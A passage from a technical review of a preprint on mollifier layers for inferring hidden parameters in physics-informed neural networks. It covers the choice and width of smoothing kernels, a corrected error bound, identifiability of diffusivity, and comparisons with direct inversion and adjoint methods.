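Mollifiers and automatic differentiation can also work together. *Enabling Automatic Differentiation with Mollified Graph Neural Operators* (Lin, 2025) uses a network that computes its output at each location from the points within a certain radius. A sharp cutoff would make the output jump whenever a point entered or left the neighbourhood, so a mollifier inside the network fades the points out smoothly, which lets automatic differentiation supply the derivatives. The method works on irregular clouds of points, where its errors were about a hundredth of those of a machine-learning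 baseline with a comparable running time. It still uses nested differentiation, so the computational graph still grows at high orders.

### Nonlinear terms

The identity applies to derivatives of *u* itself. Some equations contain the derivative of a nonlinear function of *u*, such as ∇²(*u*²), which no fixed kernel can produce from *g*.

The equation contains the Laplacian of the square of the average of *g*. Convolving *g*² with ∇²η instead gives the Laplacian of the average of *g*². If *g* takes the values 0 and 2 at two equally weighted points, the square of the average is 1, but the average of the squares is 2.

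The chain rule solves the problem. For any smooth function *f*,

$$\nabla^2 f(u)=f'(u)\,\nabla^2u+f''(u)\,|\nabla u|^2 ,$$

where |∇*u*|² is the sum of the squared slopes in the two directions. Convolutions with η, its two slopes and its Laplacian supply everything on the right. The rest is multiplication at each grid point. As a check in one dimension, take *u* = *x*² and *f*(*u*) = *u*², so that *f*(*u*) = *x*⁴ and the second derivative should be 12*x*². The formula gives 2*x*² × 2 + 2 × (2*x*)², which is 12*x*².

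The model of DNA needs this expansion. It contains the Laplacian of a chemical potential, a quantity whose differences from place to place drive diffusion:

$$\mu_d=-\phi_e+\phi_h(\phi_m-\phi_h)(\phi_m-2\phi_h)-\delta^2\nabla^2\phi_d .$$

Here φ<sub>h</sub> and φ<sub>e</sub> are the fractions of space that tightly and loosely packed DNA occupy, φ<sub>d</sub> is the difference between them, and φ<sub>m</sub> and δ are constants. The middle term is a cubic in φ<sub>h</sub>. Working out its two derivatives and applying the chain rule gives

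$$\nabla^2\mu_d=-\nabla^2\phi_e+(\phi_m^2-6\phi_m\phi_h+6\phi_h^2)\nabla^2\phi_h+(12\phi_h-6\phi_m)|\nabla\phi_h|^2-\delta^2\nabla^2\nabla^2\phi_d .$$

Only the last term is of fourth order, and one convolution with ∇²∇²η takes care of it.

A programmer could also compute μ<sub>d</sub> at every grid point, using only second derivatives, and then convolve it with ∇²η. This avoids the fourth-derivative kernel, which oscillates even more strongly near its edge than η″. But the second convolution smooths again, so the result is the Laplacian of an averaged μ<sub>d</sub> and uses values from a neighbourhood of twice the radius.

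Bhartari and colleagues say they compute the high-order derivatives in this equation with analytic mollifier convolutions, which is consistent with either route. Their appendix on the DNA model gives the formula for μ<sub>d</sub> without expanding its Laplacian. Elsewhere they write that μ<sub>d</sub> is proportional to ∇²φ<sub>d</sub>, which would leave only the fourth-order term. That is a fair way to explain why the equation is fourth-order, but a program that implemented it as written would solve a different equation. The choice matters for reproducing the results because the inferred reaction rate has to balance whatever the code computes for ∇²μ<sub>d</sub>.

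### The four kernels

Bhartari and colleagues require a kernel to be smooth, to be zero outside a bounded region and never to be negative. They list four candidates, each restricted to distances below *R*:

| Kernel | Formula as printed | Likely intended formula | At the edge | Highest derivative it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | −(*x*² − *R*²) | *R*² − *x*² | kink | first |
| Quartic | −(*x*² − *R*²)² | (*R*² − *x*²)² | no kink, but the curvature jumps | second |
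| Sine | sin(π*Rx*/2 + π/2) | cos(π*x*/2*R*) | kink | first |
| Exponential | e<sup>−1/(1−*x*²)</sup> | e<sup>−1/(1−(*x*/*R*)²)</sup> | smooth to every order | any |

Only the exponential bump meets the smoothness condition. The other kernels are smooth inside the region but not at its edge, where they join the zero values outside. For example, the slope of the quadratic kernel jumps from −2*R* to 0 at *x* = *R*. The kernel's true second derivative therefore includes an infinitely narrow spike at each edge, which the formula for the inside leaves out.

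The quadratic kernel's second derivative is −2 everywhere inside its region, so convolving with it adds up the nearby values of *g* and reverses the sign, which doesn't measure curvature. For a field that equals 1 everywhere, the kernel, scaled to a total weight of one, would give a second derivative of −3/*R*² instead of 0. Its third and fourth derivatives are zero inside the region, so the highest term in a fourth-order equation would disappear. The cosine kernel also has a kink at the edge, and its second derivative is a negative multiple of the kernel itself. The quartic kernel works for second derivatives because its slope reaches zero at the edge, but it fails for third and higher derivatives.

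The printed formula for the quartic kernel also has a minus sign that makes it negative everywhere. Dividing the kernel by its total, which is negative too, would cancel the sign. Even without that step, the error would do little harm, because the network could learn to output −*g*, which would give the correct *u* and all its derivatives. The network can similarly compensate for a kernel with the wrong total weight, for example by halving its output if the weights are all twice too large. But a very small total makes training harder. With *R* = 0.15 in two dimensions, the unscaled exponential has a total weight of about 0.0105, so *g* would have to be about 95 times larger than the field it represents.

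The missing or misplaced *R* in the sine and exponential formulas is more serious if taken literally. With *R* = 0.15, both functions would still be above 97 per cent of their central height at the edge of the region, where they would drop abruptly. Their formulas could not then give even a first derivative correctly. These are probably typesetting errors, since another passage in the same appendix divides the distance by the radius when it defines the exponential kernel.

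The team compared the four kernels on the Langevin equation, which contains only a first derivative. All four, in their intended forms, can compute that derivative, and the lower-order polynomial captured noise in the unknown force better than the higher-order one. That ranking does not apply to the other equations. The heat equation needs a second derivative, which rules out the quadratic and the cosine, and the preprint used the exponential bump for it. Of the four, only the exponential bump can compute, in a single convolution, the fourth derivative in the DNA model.

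## How wide the kernel should be

Besides the kernel's shape, the user of a mollifier layer chooses only its radius, *R*. A wide kernel averages over many grid points, so their random errors largely cancel, but it also flattens real features that are not much wider than the kernel. A narrow kernel preserves these features but also keeps the errors.

### A noisy sine wave

The trade-off is easiest to see without a network, using readings of sin(2π*x*) at points *h* = 0.01 apart. Each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ = 0.01. The true second derivative has an amplitude of 4π², or about 39.5.

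The simplest estimate uses three neighbouring readings:

$$\frac{g_{j+1}-2g_j+g_{j-1}}{h^2}.$$

The squares of independent errors add, so the weights 1, −2 and 1, divided by *h*², turn an error of σ in each value into an error of √6 σ/*h*² = 245, six times the amplitude of the quantity itself.

Now smooth the readings with the quartic kernel, scaled to a total weight of one:

$$\eta_R(x)=\frac{15}{16R}\left(1-\frac{x^2}{R^2}\right)^2,\qquad \eta_R''(x)=\frac{15}{4R^3}\left(\frac{3x^2}{R^2}-1\right).$$

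Each reading enters the second derivative with a weight of *h* times η<sub>*R*</sub>″. Adding the squared weights, and treating the sum as an integral, gives

$$\text{noise}\approx\sigma\sqrt{h\int \eta_R''(x)^2\,dx}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{22.5\,h}{R^5}} .$$

Doubling the radius therefore reduces the noise by a factor of 2<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 5.7.

The cost is a loss of amplitude. A symmetric kernel turns a sine wave into the same sine wave multiplied by a factor *A*, which depends only on *a* = 2π*R*/wavelength. For the quartic kernel,

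$$A=\frac{15\left[(3-a^2)\sin a-3a\cos a\right]}{a^5}\approx 1-\frac{a^2}{14}\quad\text{for small } a.$$

The second derivative shrinks by the same factor. The last column of the table gives the root-mean-square error over the whole wave from the noise and the lost amplitude combined.

| Method | Noise | Loss of amplitude | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point difference | 245 | 0.03% | 245 |
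| Kernel, *R* = 0.03 | 30 | 0.25% | 30 |
| Kernel, *R* = 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.8% | 1.7 |
| Kernel, *R* = 0.2 | 0.27 | 11% | 3.0 |

The best radius is about 0.12, where the total error is 1.5. But a kernel of that radius would remove 69 per cent of a wave with a wavelength of 0.2, so a field with both broad and fine features has no single best radius.

The noise formula slightly overestimates the noise for narrow kernels. Smoothing on the grid and then taking the three-point difference gives 24, 1.4 and 0.26 for the three radii. Smoothing first also avoids the error from the grid sum. If η<sub>*R*</sub>″ were sampled at the grid points, with half weight at the two edges, that error would be roughly 3.75*h*²/*R*⁴ times the field, or 463 times the field at *R* = 0.03.

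The best radius also depends on which quantity the user wants, and fourth derivatives need the widest kernels. For the sine wave itself, the formulas give an optimum of about 0.034, less than a third of the optimum for its second derivative. At that smaller radius, the noise in the second derivative is around 20, half the derivative's true amplitude. In general, the noise in a derivative of order *n* is inversely proportional to *R*<sup>*n*+1/2</sup> on a line and to *R*<sup>*n*+1</sup> in the plane, where a wider kernel takes in more points.

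### Smoothing a trained output

A mollifier layer smooths the network's raw output *g* and not the measurements, which changes both sides of the trade-off.

The network can compensate for the amplitude lost in smoothing. With *R* = 0.2, the kernel passes 89 per cent of the sine wave's amplitude, so the network can learn to output 1.12 sin(2π*x*). The smoothed field is then sin(2π*x*), and convolving the network's output with η<sub>*R*</sub>″ gives the second derivative of sin(2π*x*) with no loss of amplitude.

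The network can also restore noise in the same way. Suppose the measurements contain the ripple from the metal plate, with a height of 0.01 and a wavelength of 0.1. A kernel with *R* = 0.1 passes only 2.9 per cent of the ripple and reverses its sign. To reproduce the ripple in *u*, the network would need one in *g* about 35 times as high, at 0.35. If training produces that solution, the second derivative of *u* contains an error of 39.5, just as it would without a kernel.

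The main safeguard against this is that the network learns the ripple slowly. The kernel multiplies the ripple's part of the training gradient by 0.029 on the backward pass, then shrinks any resulting change in *g* by the same factor on the forward pass. If training adjusted the grid values of *g* directly by plain gradient descent, the ripple would enter *u* about 1,200 times more slowly than without the kernel, while the broad sine wave would enter at 94 per cent of its usual speed. These ratios are only a guide, because real training adjusts the network's weights and the Adam optimiser rescales the gradients. Networks also tend to learn broad features faster than fine ones, which helps.

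The amount of smoothing thus depends on both the kernel's radius and the length of training. Bhartari and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data on the Langevin and heat equations and for 500 on the reaction–diffusion equation. A longer run with the same kernel could fit more of the noise, making the derivatives worse even as the data loss kept falling.

The quartic kernel completely removes waves of certain wavelengths, including one of about 1.09*R*. Training cannot restore these waves, because no choice of *g* can put them into *u*.

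### The error bound

The preprint offers a theorem under the heading of convergence guarantees for the layer. Its proof applies the kernel directly to noisy measurements, each wrong by at most ε, so it covers cases like the sine wave and says nothing about a trained *g*. For the first derivative, and with *R* in place of the preprint's δ, the printed bound is

$$|\text{error}|\le C_1R+C_2(h+\varepsilon),$$

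where *C*₁ and *C*₂ do not depend on *R*, *h* or ε. This formula is smallest at *R* = 0, which would mean that smoothing never helps. The sine wave shows otherwise, and a short derivation locates the problem.

Write the measurements as *g* = *f* + *n*, where *f* is the true field and *n* is the error. The derivative of the smoothed data then differs from *f*′ by two terms:

$$(\eta_R*g)'-f'=\left(\eta_R*f'-f'\right)+\eta_R'*n .$$

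The first term is the bias, the difference between the average slope near a point and the slope at that point. If |*f*″| is at most *M*, the slope changes by at most *MR* over the kernel's radius *R*, so the bias is at most *MR*.

The noise term is at most ε times the integral of |η<sub>*R*</sub>′|. The kernel rises from zero to its peak and falls back to zero, so this integral is twice the peak's height, which is proportional to 1/*R*. For the quartic kernel, the noise term is at most 1.875ε/*R*, which grows without limit as *R* shrinks.

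Each further derivative of the kernel brings another factor of 1/*R*. The grid spacing acts like additional noise, because each reading has to represent a whole cell, within which the field can change by an amount proportional to *h*. For a derivative of order *n*, the bound becomes

$$|\text{error}|\le C\left(R+\frac{h+\varepsilon}{R^n}\right).$$

The preprint takes its result from *Discrete mollification and automatic numerical differentiation* (Murio, Mejía and Zhan, 1998). *Source terms identification for time fractional diffusion equation* (Murio and Mejía, 2008), by two of the same three authors, gives the bound with the missing factor for both *n* = 1 and *n* = 2. *Solving the inverse potential problem in the parabolic equation* (2023), which applies neural networks to a different inverse problem, includes a lemma with the same 1/*R*² factor for the noise in a mollified Laplacian.

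The factor 1/*R* seems to have dropped out in the preprint's appendix. One step there bounds the difference between the slopes of the smoothed noisy data and the smoothed exact data by *Ch*², with no noise term. The corresponding lemma in Murio and Mejía includes the noise, and its constant for the squared grid spacing depends on the radius. The preprint does mention that the operator norm, the largest factor by which smoothing and differentiating can magnify an error, is of order 1/*R*.

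The printed version cannot be proved, because it would let a user shrink *R* and *h* until the error was proportional to ε alone. Ramm, in *An essay on some problems of approximation theory*, proves that no method can achieve this, even with a reading at every point. Suppose all the readings are zero. The true field could contain a parabolic hump of height ε that starts at some point, or the same hump upside down, since both stay within the allowed error. If the hump's second derivative has size *M*, its slope at the starting point is √(2*M*ε), and the slope of the upside-down hump is the negative of that. Any slope a method returns there is wrong by at least √(2*M*ε) for one of the two fields. If *M* is the sine wave's largest second derivative and ε = 0.01, this minimum error is 0.89, compared with a largest slope of 6.3 for the sine wave itself.

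The preprint has a second gap, because it assumes a bound on the field's slope but not on its second derivative. Ramm shows by the same argument that this assumption is too weak. As ε shrinks, the hump can become narrower and more sharply curved while its slope stays the same, so the error never goes away.

### The corrected optimum

The corrected bound is smallest when the radius is proportional to (*h* + ε)<sup>1/(*n*+1)</sup>, and the error at that radius has the same order.

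| Derivative | Best radius, up to a constant | For *h* + ε = 0.01 | Reduction in *h* + ε needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (*h* + ε)<sup>1/2</sup> | 0.10 | 4 times |
| Second | (*h* + ε)<sup>1/3</sup> | 0.22 | 8 times |
| Fourth | (*h* + ε)<sup>1/5</sup> | 0.40 | 32 times |

These are worst-case rates, and the bias shrinks faster for smooth fields. A symmetric kernel weights the field equally on both sides, so the first-order changes cancel and the bias shrinks as *R*², as it did for the sine wave. *Stable Computations by Discrete Mollification* (Acosta and Mejía, 2014) gives a bound of this kind for the first derivative, in which the noise is still divided by the width. Random errors also partly cancel, whereas the bound assumes that they all add up.

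The preprint recommends a radius of about √*h*. For a first derivative, this agrees with the corrected optimum as long as the noise is no larger than the grid spacing. The printed bound does not justify choosing √*h*, so the missing factor looks like an error in copying a correct result.

The correction matters more for higher derivatives, to which the appendix extends the same formula. With *R* = √*h*, the noise term in the corrected bound is (*h* + ε)/*h* for a second derivative, which never falls below 1 however fine the grid is. For a fourth derivative it is at least 1/*h*, which grows as the grid gets finer. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee convergence when the √*h* rule is applied to the heat or reaction–diffusion equation.

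### The kernel comparison on the Langevin equation

Bhartari and colleagues compared kernel widths on one problem, the Langevin equation with a force that is constant apart from random noise. The network has to recover that noise, so smoothing it away counts as an error.

Various kernels gave an accurate mean force but differed on the fluctuations. Wide quadratic kernels did worse when the noise was large, and narrow ones missed its finer variations. The best size was 10 to 15 grid points, a radius of roughly 0.045 to 0.07 at a spacing of 0.01. The appendix gives a radius of 0.3 for a seven-point kernel on this grid, but three steps of 0.01 make 0.03, and the radii for the other two grids match this calculation. The best radii are of the same order as √*h* = 0.1, and a bound with unknown constants cannot predict them more precisely.

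Smoothing explains why the wide kernels failed, but not why the narrow ones did, since narrow kernels should let more fine detail through. The preprint attributes the optimum to the mix of frequencies in the underlying function, which explains only the failure of the wide kernels. The narrow ones may have failed because the grid sum was inaccurate. If a programmer evaluates the derivative of the quadratic kernel at every grid point, including both edges, the computed slope of a straight line is 56 per cent too large with 7 points and 22 per cent too large with 15.

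The finding that lower-order polynomials track noise better is based on two kernels, the quadratic and the quartic. It is a bit surprising because, at equal radius, the quartic has more of its weight near the centre and would preserve about 19 per cent more of the variance if it smoothed white noise directly. Training the network's output could reverse the order, though. For ripples much shorter than the kernel, the fraction that passes falls roughly as 1/*a*² for the quadratic, because of the kink at its edge, and as 1/*a*³ for the quartic. A network with the quadratic kernel could therefore put fine fluctuations back into *u* more easily. If that explains the finding, the same property would be a drawback wherever the noise comes from the measuring instrument.

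Bhartari and colleagues caution that the best choices may differ for other functions. The preprint has no such comparison for the heat or reaction–diffusion equation, where the radius matters more because the derivatives are of higher order.

### Tuning without the right answer

In a synthetic test, the researcher knows the hidden parameter and can try different kernel radii until the estimate matches it. This is not possible with a microscope image, where the true parameter is unknown. Bhartari and colleagues describe their layer as hand-tuned and sensitive to the choice of kernel, and they list adaptive or learned kernels as future work. A radius learned from the data loss alone would probably shrink towards zero, because a narrower kernel makes the noise easier to fit.

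In the older mollification literature, Murio and colleagues chose the radius automatically by generalised cross-validation, which needs no information about the noise. Ordinary cross-validation hides one reading at a time, predicts it from its smoothed neighbours, and keeps the radius with the smallest prediction errors. The generalised version estimates the same errors from a formula, without repeating the smoothing for every reading.

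Murio and Mejía used automatic selection to recover a heat source from noisy temperatures. In their first example, the relative error in the second derivative at the middle of the domain stayed between 7.6 and 8.3 per cent as they raised the noise from 0.001 to 0.05, so it must have been almost entirely bias. This is encouraging, but the temperature in the example was very smooth.

Cross-validation selects the radius that best predicts the field, but the best radius for a derivative can be several times larger, as with the sine wave. The shortcut formula also requires the smoothed values to depend linearly on the readings, and a trained network's outputs do not. A user of the layer could instead set aside some measurements, train once for each candidate radius, and treat the radius that best predicts those measurements as a lower limit.

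### Edges and uneven grids

With a wider kernel, part of the kernel falls outside the grid at more points. On a 50 by 50 grid, this affects 42 per cent of the points for a 15-point kernel and 15 per cent for a seven-point kernel. If the software fills in zeros outside the grid, a field that equals 1 everywhere appears, with the quartic kernel, to have a second derivative of up to 1.44/*R*² near the edge, or 144 for *R* = 0.1.

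Murio and Mejía estimate the source only where the whole kernel fits inside the domain, so a wider kernel gives a smaller map. Acosta and Mejía describe several ways to keep the full domain. Padding with zeros is suitable if the field decays to zero outside. Dividing by the kernel weight that remains inside the domain keeps a constant field constant, and wrapping the data around works for periodic fields. When nothing is known about the field outside, they recommend reflecting the data at the edge. A plain mirror image puts a kink in any field that slopes at the edge, but also flipping the reflected values about the value at the edge keeps a straight line straight.

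A 1993 method by Mejía and Murio extends the data outwards along a straight line and sets the line so that the smoothed values match the readings just inside the edge. Evaluating the network slightly beyond the edge would have a similar effect, since training would adjust the values of *g* outside to make *u* fit the measurements inside.

A round kernel can also cover too few points in one direction when the grid spacing differs by direction. With steps of 0.01 horizontally and 0.05 vertically, a kernel of radius 0.1 spans 21 points horizontally and 5 vertically, but the outermost points have no weight. That leaves three points vertically, too few to average out much noise or give an accurate grid sum. Stretching the kernel vertically into an ellipse would include more points, but it would also increase the bias in that direction and add a second radius to tune.

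## From derivatives to the hidden parameter

Once the mollifier layer has supplied *u* and its derivatives, a user can get the hidden parameter λ in two ways. The network can have a second output, λ̂, which training adjusts until it fits the equation. Alternatively, the user can solve the equation for λ and substitute the smoothed derivatives.

### Solving each equation for λ

The preprint's Langevin equation is *u<sub>t</sub>* = *u* + λ, where *u* is the measured quantity, *u<sub>t</sub>* is its rate of change and λ is the unknown force. Rearranging gives

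$$\lambda = u_t-u .$$

For the steady metal plate with a known heat supply *m*, the diffusivity is, as before,

$$\lambda=-\frac{m}{\nabla^2u} .$$

The steady-state model of DNA is ∇²μ<sub>d</sub> + 2(λφ<sub>e</sub> − φ<sub>h</sub>) = 0. Here φ<sub>e</sub> and φ<sub>h</sub> are the fractions of loosely and tightly packed DNA, and μ<sub>d</sub> is the chemical potential. Loose DNA turns into tight DNA at the rate λ, and the model sets the rate of the reverse reaction to 1. This gives

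$$\lambda=\frac{2\varphi_h-\nabla^2\mu_d}{2\varphi_e} .$$

Where ∇²μ<sub>d</sub> is zero, λ is the ratio of tight to loose DNA, and no derivatives are needed. But calculating λ requires both fractions, and the preprint describes networks that output only their difference, φ<sub>d</sub>. If φ<sub>d</sub> is 0.1, the fractions could be 0.3 and 0.2, which give λ = 1.5 without diffusion, or 0.5 and 0.4, which give 1.25. To recover both fractions from φ<sub>d</sub>, the user must also know how much space the fluid between the DNA takes up.

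Bhartari and colleagues expect the rearranged equation to recover rapid variation in λ that a network output would smooth away. The equation computes λ from the derivatives of *u* instead of using the network output λ̂, which is biased towards broad features, so λ keeps any rapid variation that remains in those derivatives.

How much detail in the diffusivity can be recovered depends on the data. Suppose the diffusivity near the middle of the plate varies by 10 per cent around 1, with a wavelength of a tenth of the plate's width. The Laplacian of the temperature there is about −19.7 and also varies by 10 per cent, or 1.97. Dividing 1.97 by the squared spatial frequency, 3,950, gives a temperature ripple only 0.0005 high. The measurement error in the earlier example had the same wavelength and was 20 times as high, so no formula can separate the two without further information.

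Using the formula during training makes the PDE loss vanish. Substituting λ = −*m*/∇²*u* into the residual λ∇²*u* + *m* gives zero for any *u* with a nonzero Laplacian, so only the data loss would guide the network. The network needs the output λ̂ for the equation to influence training, and the user can apply the formula after training. Apart from the sign, the difference between λ̂ and the formula's estimate is then the residual divided by the Laplacian.

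The preprint's appendix specifies a second output for PINNsFormer and for PirateNet, another of the tested architectures, but not for the plain PINN. The appendix therefore doesn't show which route produced each score.

### Dividing by a number near zero

Consider a plate with a heater under its left half and a cooler under its right half, a temperature of sin(2π*x*) sin(π*y*) and a true diffusivity of 1 everywhere. The Laplacian is −49.35 at the hottest point and zero along the line *x* = 0.5. Now add an error of 0.5, about 1 per cent of the largest value, to the Laplacian at every point. Along the horizontal line through the middle of the plate, the formula gives:

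| Position *x* | True Laplacian | Laplacian with error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −49.35 | −48.85 | 1.01 |
| 0.49 | −3.10 | −2.60 | 1.19 |
| 0.498 | −0.62 | −0.12 | 5.16 |
| 0.499 | −0.31 | 0.19 | −1.63 |

An error this small harms the estimate only in a narrow strip, but an error of 5 would make it more than 10 per cent off over the whole heated half.

A few extreme values can dominate the average of λ over a map, so the median is a safer summary. Averaging the Laplacian before dividing, instead of averaging the quotients afterwards, also helps. On the rippled plate from the earlier example, the Laplacian averaged over one full ripple near the middle is about −19.7, which gives a λ of about 1.

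The formula for DNA has the same weakness where φ<sub>e</sub> is small. An error of 0.1 in ∇²μ<sub>d</sub> shifts λ by 0.1 where loose DNA fills half the space, and by 1 where it fills a twentieth. This makes physical sense because there is little evidence of how fast loose DNA converts in a region that has almost none. The Langevin formula involves no division, so its errors are no larger than those in *u<sub>t</sub>* and *u* combined.

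### When the measurements do not determine λ

Even the Langevin force is ambiguous if there are gaps between the readings. Multiplying the equation by e<sup>−*t*</sup> and integrating from one reading to the next gives

$$e^{-t_2}u(t_2)-e^{-t_1}u(t_1)=\int_{t_1}^{t_2}e^{-t}\lambda(t)\,dt .$$

Two exact readings therefore determine one weighted average of the force between them. If the force fluctuates randomly at every grid point and only every tenth point has a reading, the readings are not enough to recover the individual fluctuations.

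For a real plate, λ usually cannot be isolated at all. The full law of heat flow contains the term that the preprint leaves out:

$$\lambda\nabla^2u+\nabla\lambda\cdot\nabla u+m=0 .$$

This equation describes how λ changes along the direction of steepest temperature rise, so solving it requires a starting value for λ. *Diffusion Coefficients Estimation for Elliptic Partial Differential Equations* (2016) describes earlier uniqueness results that assume λ is known on the part of the boundary where the temperature decreases outward.

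*Identifiability of Diffusion Coefficients for Source Terms of Non-Uniform Sign* (Bachmayr and Nguyen, 2018) gives an example of two materials with the same temperature but different diffusivities. Take a bar from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1 with a heat supply of 1 everywhere and the temperature −½(*x* + ½)². A diffusivity of 1 satisfies the full law, but so does 1 + 1/(*x* + ½), which falls from 3 at the left end to 1.67 at the right. The second derivative of the temperature is −1 everywhere, so the preprint's formula returns 1 in both cases. If the bar is made of the second material, that result is too low by a factor of three at the left end, even with perfect data.

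The extra term can also provide information where the preprint's simplified equation gives none. In a stretch of bar without a heater, the heat flow is the same at every point, so a section with half the conductivity has twice the temperature slope.

Bachmayr and Nguyen prove that, under the full law, the temperature determines a reasonably smooth λ if two conditions hold. The first is that the temperature is constant along the boundary or λ is known there. The second is that the slope is nonzero almost everywhere or every patch of the plate contains some heating or cooling.

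Even when only one λ fits the data, small measurement errors can change it greatly. Cen, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Analysis of Unsupervised Learning Approaches for Parameter Identification in PDEs*, survey bounds on how much λ can change when the measured field changes. One, due to Falk, limits the error in λ to a constant times the square root of the error in the slope, so slopes 100 times as accurate improve the bound only tenfold. It requires the temperature to rise at some minimum rate in one fixed direction across the whole plate, which rules out a hot spot in the middle. Another bound, for a plate heated only from its edges, depends on the error in the temperature itself, raised to a power of at most 1/12, so halving the bound takes measurements at least 4,096 times as accurate. These bounds cover the worst case, and the error for a particular plate may be much smaller.

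### Smoothing and dividing without a network

If there is a reading at every grid point, it may be possible to apply the formulas without a network, by smoothing the readings, differentiating them and dividing. In the noisy sine wave example, a kernel of suitable width gave the second derivative, whose amplitude was 39.5, to within 1.5. On a grid of 2,500 points, convolution with a 7 by 7 table takes about 120,000 multiplications, so the whole calculation would be nearly instant.

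Medical researchers already do this in magnetic resonance elastography, which measures the stiffness of tissue by sending vibrations through it and imaging the movement. For a uniform, nearly incompressible tissue, the stiffness is

$$G=-\frac{\rho\omega^2u}{\nabla^2u},$$

where *u* is the displacement, ρ is the density and ω is the angular frequency of the vibration. This is the plate formula with ρω²*u* in place of the heater. The pipeline in *Accelerated MR Elastography Using Learned Neural Network Representation* (2026) removes noise with wavelets, applies a further low-pass filter, and then solves for the stiffness algebraically.

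Iftikhar, Ahmad and Kolipaka (2025), in *Deep Learning-Driven Inversion Framework for Shear Modulus Estimation in Magnetic Resonance Elastography*, criticise a widely used version of direct inversion for assuming a uniform medium and for its sensitivity to noise, which they trace to the Laplacian. They instead train a network on simulated pairs of displacement fields and stiffness maps. *Ultrasound and Magnetic Resonance Elastography of the Neck* (2026) describes a remedy that keeps direct inversion but combines several vibration frequencies. This probably also helps with the division, because the points where a wave and its Laplacian are both zero move when the frequency changes. The review also reports that physics-informed networks handled noise better than conventional numerical methods.

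Bhartari and colleagues include only neural networks in their main comparison, so they do not test this simpler alternative in the preprint. It would be a strong baseline for the dense synthetic data. It would also apply to the DNA images, which the team smooths onto a regular grid before passing them to the network.

A network is easier to justify when data are sparse. If only a tenth of the grid points have readings, a round kernel with weight at 25 points covers 2.5 readings on average, but fitting a quadratic surface takes at least six. A network fills the gaps by fitting one continuous function to all the readings. Splines or a wider kernel can also fill gaps, so a fair test would compare the network with them.

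Training *u* and λ̂ together can also suppress noise. A ripple in *u* would require a very large ripple in λ̂ to keep the residual at zero, which a network biased toward smooth outputs is unlikely to produce. The PDE loss then penalizes the ripple in *u*, and training reduces it. But this works only if the true λ is smoother than the noise, and the rearranged formula is most attractive when λ varies rapidly. To suppress noise and still recover a rapidly varying λ, a user needs some other way to tell real variation from error.

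### Enforcing the equation as a constraint

A PINN adds the data loss to the PDE loss, so *u* can depart slightly from the equation to follow noisy data. The same is true of the mollified version. A stricter approach is to consider only fields that solve the equation for some λ and find the λ whose solution fits the data best.

The difference is large when λ is a single number. For example, the equation −λ*u*″ = sin(π*x*), with *u* = 0 at both ends of the unit interval, has the solution *u* = sin(π*x*)/(π²λ), which peaks at 0.101 for λ = 1. If the measurements of *u* contain an error of 0.001 sin(20π*x*), about 1 per cent of the peak, dividing sin(π*x*) by −*u*″ at each point gives values of λ such as 0.20 and −0.34 near the middle. A least-squares fit of the exact solution to evenly spaced readings still gives λ = 1, because changing λ only rescales sin(π*x*), and the error multiplied by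 sin(π*x*) averages to zero.

In *BiLO* (*Journal of Computational Physics*, 2026), Zhang, Miles and colleagues pursue this with a network that takes both the position and the parameter as inputs. Training on the equation aims to make both the residual and its derivative with respect to λ zero at the current λ. The condition on the derivative makes the network respond to a small change in λ as the true solution would. In the example, the network has to learn that the peak falls by about 0.101 per unit of λ at λ = 1. The data loss can then adjust λ directly, whereas in an ordinary PINN λ̂ gets its gradient only from the PDE loss. The two levels of training run simultaneously, starting from an initial guess of λ.

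When λ is an unknown function, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on its slope, because a wavy enough λ could reproduce the noise even under a strict constraint. They report that their method is more accurate than PINNs on several kinds of equation and does not require balancing the data loss against the PDE loss. Their network still relies on automatic differentiation, and the second condition adds another derivative, so a fourth-order equation would bring back the memory problem that mollifier layers address.

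Classical adjoint optimisation enforces the equation with an ordinary numerical solver. On a grid, the PDE becomes a matrix equation, *A*(λ)*u* = *b*, and the mismatch with the data *d* is *J* = ½|*u* − *d*|². The obvious way to find how *J* depends on 2,500 unknown values of λ is to change each one slightly and solve again, which takes 2,500 extra solutions. The adjoint method instead solves one additional equation,

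$$A^{T}z=u-d,\qquad\text{and then}\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\lambda_i}=-z\cdot\frac{\partial A}{\partial\lambda_i}u .$$

Each round needs only two solutions, however many unknowns there are. The method never differentiates the measurements, but it still needs a penalty to keep λ from fitting the noise. Cen and colleagues describe a rule that sets the penalty's weight in proportion to the square of the noise level.

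Zhang and colleagues note that the adjoint method gives accurate gradients but requires deriving the adjoint equation, and that the repeated solutions take a lot of computation for nonlinear or high-dimensional problems. A good starting guess can reduce the number of rounds. *A hybrid CNN-adjoint optimization framework for reconstruction of viscoelastic tissue properties* (2026) uses a trained network to make that guess from noisy displacements, then refines it with constrained optimisation.

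Both kinds of constrained method also need boundary conditions, because without them the equation has many solutions for each λ. An engineer may know the temperature along the edge of a plate, but when a small square is cut from an image of a cell nucleus, nobody knows the conditions at its edge independently of the image. The rearranged formula needs only the values under the kernel, so it is easier to apply to such a square.

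## Tests on three equations

Bhartari and colleagues tested the mollifier layer on simulated data from three equations. For each equation, they chose a hidden parameter, solved the equation with it, gave the solution to a network and compared the network's estimate with the chosen parameter. The Langevin equation is first-order and has one dimension, time. The equation for the steady metal plate is second-order and the reaction–diffusion model of DNA is effectively fourth-order, and both have two dimensions.

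Each equation was tested in several variants. The Langevin force was constant, had random noise added around a mean of −1, or changed over time with and without noise. The plate's diffusivity was uniform or varied by location, and the reaction rate varied across the simulated square region of the nucleus. Every network recovered the constant, noise-free force, so only the harder variants reveal differences between the networks.

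### The networks

The team's PINN adds three components to the original design. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, layer normalisation rescales the values inside a layer, and Fourier features replace the raw coordinates with sines and cosines of them. Fourier features usually help a network to represent fine detail, but the team's frequencies run only from −3 to 3. On the Langevin tests' time interval, from 0 to 1, sin(3*t*) completes less than half a cycle, so these features do little to help the network represent noise that changes at every grid point.

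The second network is PirateNet. In *PirateNets*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) traced the poor performance of deep PINNs to unsuitable starting weights, which make the network's derivatives hard to train. A PirateNet's blocks at first pass their input through almost unchanged, so the network starts out shallow and deepens during training.

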